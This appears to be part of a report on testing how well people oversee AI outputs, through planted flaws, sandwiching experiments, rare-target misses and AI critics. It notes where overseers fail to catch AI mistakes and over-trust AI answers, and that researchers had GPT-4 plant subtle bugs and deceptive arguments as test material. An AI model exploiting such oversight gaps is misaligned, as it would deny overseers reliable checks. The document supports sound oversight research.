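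Even these intervals are too narrow if a few people supplied all the verdicts. Suppose six people each judged ten of the flawed outputs, and each person's verdicts were slightly correlated with one another (a correlation of 0.1). The 60 verdicts then carry about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the interval for the 75% widens to about 58–87%. Recruiting more people helps more than giving the same people more outputs.

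A perfect score also doesn't show that overseers would catch every flaw. If they miss a share *m* of flaws, the chance that they miss none of *n* planted ones is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/n. Catching all 60 flaws is therefore compatible with a miss rate of 5%, and catching all 20 in a smaller test is compatible with a miss rate of about 15%.

A rendering can raise the detection rate but slow the manager down so much that fewer flaws are caught overall. If the manager detects 75% of flaws with the rendering but needs 30 minutes per output, and detects 60% without it in 10 minutes, an hour allows two checks with the rendering or six without. When more outputs are waiting than the manager can check, checking without the rendering catches over twice as many flaws.

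*ExCritique* (2026) tested a visual tool for finding bad AI-written explanations. People found more problematic explanations with it than with a baseline tool, even in a short, timed task. Interpreting a count like this also requires a false alarm rate.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A detection rate for planted flaws applies to an AI's own mistakes only if the two are about equally hard to spot. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five collections of flawed solutions for research on oversight, some with planted errors and some with errors that AI models really made:

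| Subject | Where the errors came from |
| --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 put an error into a correct solution, and the researchers reviewed it |
| Graduate-level science | GPT-4 drafted an argument for a wrong answer, and experts usually revised it to be more deceptive |
| Programming | GPT-4 put a subtle bug into a working program, and the researchers kept bugs that it later failed to find |
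| Medicine | GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions that it found hard |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | Mistakes in arguments that models wrote for both possible answers |

The science experts tried to write errors that would fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. An overseer who misses these might still catch an AI's ordinary mistakes. Testing the manager with a crude flaw, such as an empty calendar, would overstate how well they catch such mistakes.

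Real mistakes avoid this difficulty, but someone has to find them first. For the medical collection, two clinicians answered each of 319 questions, typically spending about half an hour on each. On 97 questions, neither chose the official answer, so the researchers marked those as unreliable. In the arguments about surgery, both reviewers faulted 598 of 2,383 sentences and disagreed on whether another 479 were flawed.

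Reviewers' expectations can also shift the results. Partway through the medical work, the researchers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. Agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58% for the clinician who reviewed every question, but hardly changed for the others. A test of a rendering should therefore tell both groups the same thing about how many flaws to expect.

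Tests that use planted flaws can also miss a whole stage of the work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in AI-written plans for writing tasks, but deliberately left out errors that appear only when the AI carries out a plan. The trip to Japan in He and colleagues' study went wrong at that stage.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted natural errors instead. In three X-ray experiments that a person ran with AI agents, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors, often using pictures that one of the agents had made. These figures aren't quite detection rates, because other agents may have caught many errors before the person had a chance to, and nobody could count the errors that everyone missed.

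### Scoring non-experts against experts

*Sandwiching* experiments test whether help can bring non-experts up to the level of experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed the method in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The name refers to the AI's position between the two groups. It is capable of a task that the non-experts can't do alone, but in ordinary use it is less reliable than the experts.

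The non-experts use the AI, together with some method of overseeing it, to do the task as reliably as they can. They get no help from the experts, who judge the results afterwards. The researchers then improve the method and repeat the experiment. One way to score a method is

share of the gap closed = (non-experts with help − non-experts alone) ÷ (experts − non-experts alone).

If non-experts score 50% alone and 65% with a rendering, and experts score 90%, the rendering closes 15 points of the 40-point gap, or about 38%. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who, like the clinic manager, want software but can neither fully specify it nor check the result.

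In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people who could chat with an AI answered questions better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people did worse on factual questions when they exchanged more than one message with the AI. The researchers suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the AI's answers to the rest. This works as long as people know things the AI doesn't, but it requires no skill at spotting the AI's mistakes.

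They then ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, which few participants could answer from memory. In one, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. In the other, 106 freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

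| Who answered | Chat experiment | Research experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| People without AI | 55% | 73% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 74% |
| People with the AI and the extra help | 73% | 73% |

The people without AI in the research experiment were a separate group of ten who could search the web. Everyone else could have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the AI, without catching any of its mistakes.

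The arguments for both answers did make people more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong, though this result came from an exploratory analysis. The research list did not. Experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The freelancers' online research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. In the same way, a manager who checks five appointments and finds them all in the right place could become surer of the whole import.

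Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 freelancers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer was harmful. Both experiments also used old AI models. A newer model that is right more often would leave people fewer mistakes to catch and make it harder for them to do better than if they accepted all its answers.

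### Why people miss rare flaws

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known study of how often people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in their artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%.

Later research has confirmed the effect many times. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker.

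The most useful study for the manager took place in a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, so half of what they saw showed cancer.

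| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Test session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed during normal work. The settings differed in more than the number of cancers, since the radiologists knew that the session was a study. But people would normally try harder with real patients, so poor motivation is unlikely to explain the misses. For AI outputs, this suggests testing overseers during their ordinary work, with planted flaws rare enough not to change what the overseers expect.

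A particular kind of flaw can be rare even when flaws in general are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A manager who regularly finds misspelt names might still miss the one screen that shows a patient somebody else's records.

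Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their misses when they could correct their last answer, and attribute those misses to hasty responses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention. If haste is the main cause, simply adding an "undo" button beside "approve" could prevent some misses, but it would do little for a manager whose attention had lapsed.

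### Planting flaws in everyday work

Airports in many countries routinely test baggage screeners with fictional threats. A system called *threat image projection* adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that the threat was fictional. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

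*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes this system and tests whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched screens full of letters for rare targets. In some sessions, the researchers added screens with planted targets and told the students afterwards where each one had been. In an experiment with two kinds of target, a T and an O, this raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a reliable change in false alarms.

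But in another experiment, students whose planted targets were all the same letter got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that they improved because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, not because they searched more of the screen. If every planted flaw in the booking system is a double booking, the manager will probably get better only at finding double bookings.

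Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. The clinic might therefore do as well with a second reviewer, if it can afford one.

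Planted flaws also show roughly what share of flaws a reviewer catches, which adding a second reviewer doesn't. Suppose a programmer plants 20 flaws during a year, and the manager catches 15 of them and 6 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 8 real flaws (6 ÷ 0.75), and the manager missed about 2. With only 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 53% to 89%, so the number missed could easily be between 1 and 5.

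The clinic must also keep planted flaws from reaching patients. Evans and colleagues gave their test cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records. The booking system would need a similar safeguard, such as a separate copy for the planted flaws, so that real appointments don't change when the manager approves one.

### AI assistants that point at suspected flaws

An AI can also help overseers by reading the output and pointing out possible flaws. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues tested this with AI-written critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did without help. *FindTheFlaws* calls this promising but notes that the tasks were fairly simple, so an overseer could easily check whether a critique was right.

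In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checked facts more accurately with an AI assistant. But people relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. They also found that combining people's ratings with an AI's, according to how confident the AI was, worked better than using either alone.

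Researchers have since applied AI critics to much harder material. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a system that reviewed papers for AAAI-26, an AI conference. When the researchers planted errors in published papers, the system caught more of them than the underlying model did alone. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These preferences show that the reviews seemed useful, but the planted-error test is better evidence that the system finds real mistakes.

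An overseer may be unable to judge the critique either. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and credited AI reviewers with some good points that the human reviewers had missed. But one scientist, assessing an AI's criticism, admitted to being "not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable". The clinic manager would be in the same position with almost any criticism of the code.

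The manager could instead ask the AI critic for a reproducer, meaning steps or code that make the flaw appear, such as logging in as one patient and opening another's appointment. Reproducers can be wrong too. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined bug reports for open-source software and found that maintainers, the people who look after a project, rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1% of others. Reports written with AI tended to be more complete but not necessarily more valid, so a long, well-organised report is weak evidence of a real bug.

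False alarms become a bigger problem when most outputs are sound. Suppose an AI critic flags 90% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 outputs, it would produce these flags:

| Share of outputs with a flaw | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

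In the last row, the manager would investigate about 11 sound outputs for every flawed one, and might soon start dismissing flags without looking. The critic would still save a lot of work, because 892 of the 1,000 outputs would have no flag and only one of those would be flawed. But its benefit depends on how people respond to the flags, so a test has to measure the manager and critic together as well as the critic alone.

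### AI that inspects the pictures

An AI can also check a rendering in the manager's place, for example by searching thousands of screenshots for errors. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared people and AI models that inspected screenshots for usability problems. About 17% of the problems Gemini reported and 18% of those ChatGPT reported were false, compared with between 0% and 14% for the human inspectors. Gemini reported aligned items as misaligned. ChatGPT often reported missing feedback, although a screenshot can't show how a system responds.

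Newer models are better but still make elementary mistakes with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers deliberately built the test from questions that some models got wrong, so the results don't show how often models misread pictures in general.

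The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. An AI that spots a double booking in one screenshot may therefore miss it in another with slightly different colours. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

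The clinic can find some flaws without using the picture. For example, an ordinary program can find every double booking by comparing the times in a list of appointments. An AI inspector makes more sense for flaws that exist only on the screen, such as an overlay that covers the "confirm" button. The clinic can test the inspector with planted flaws too, but should show it each flaw several times and in several versions, because one correct answer doesn't show that it would catch the flaw again.
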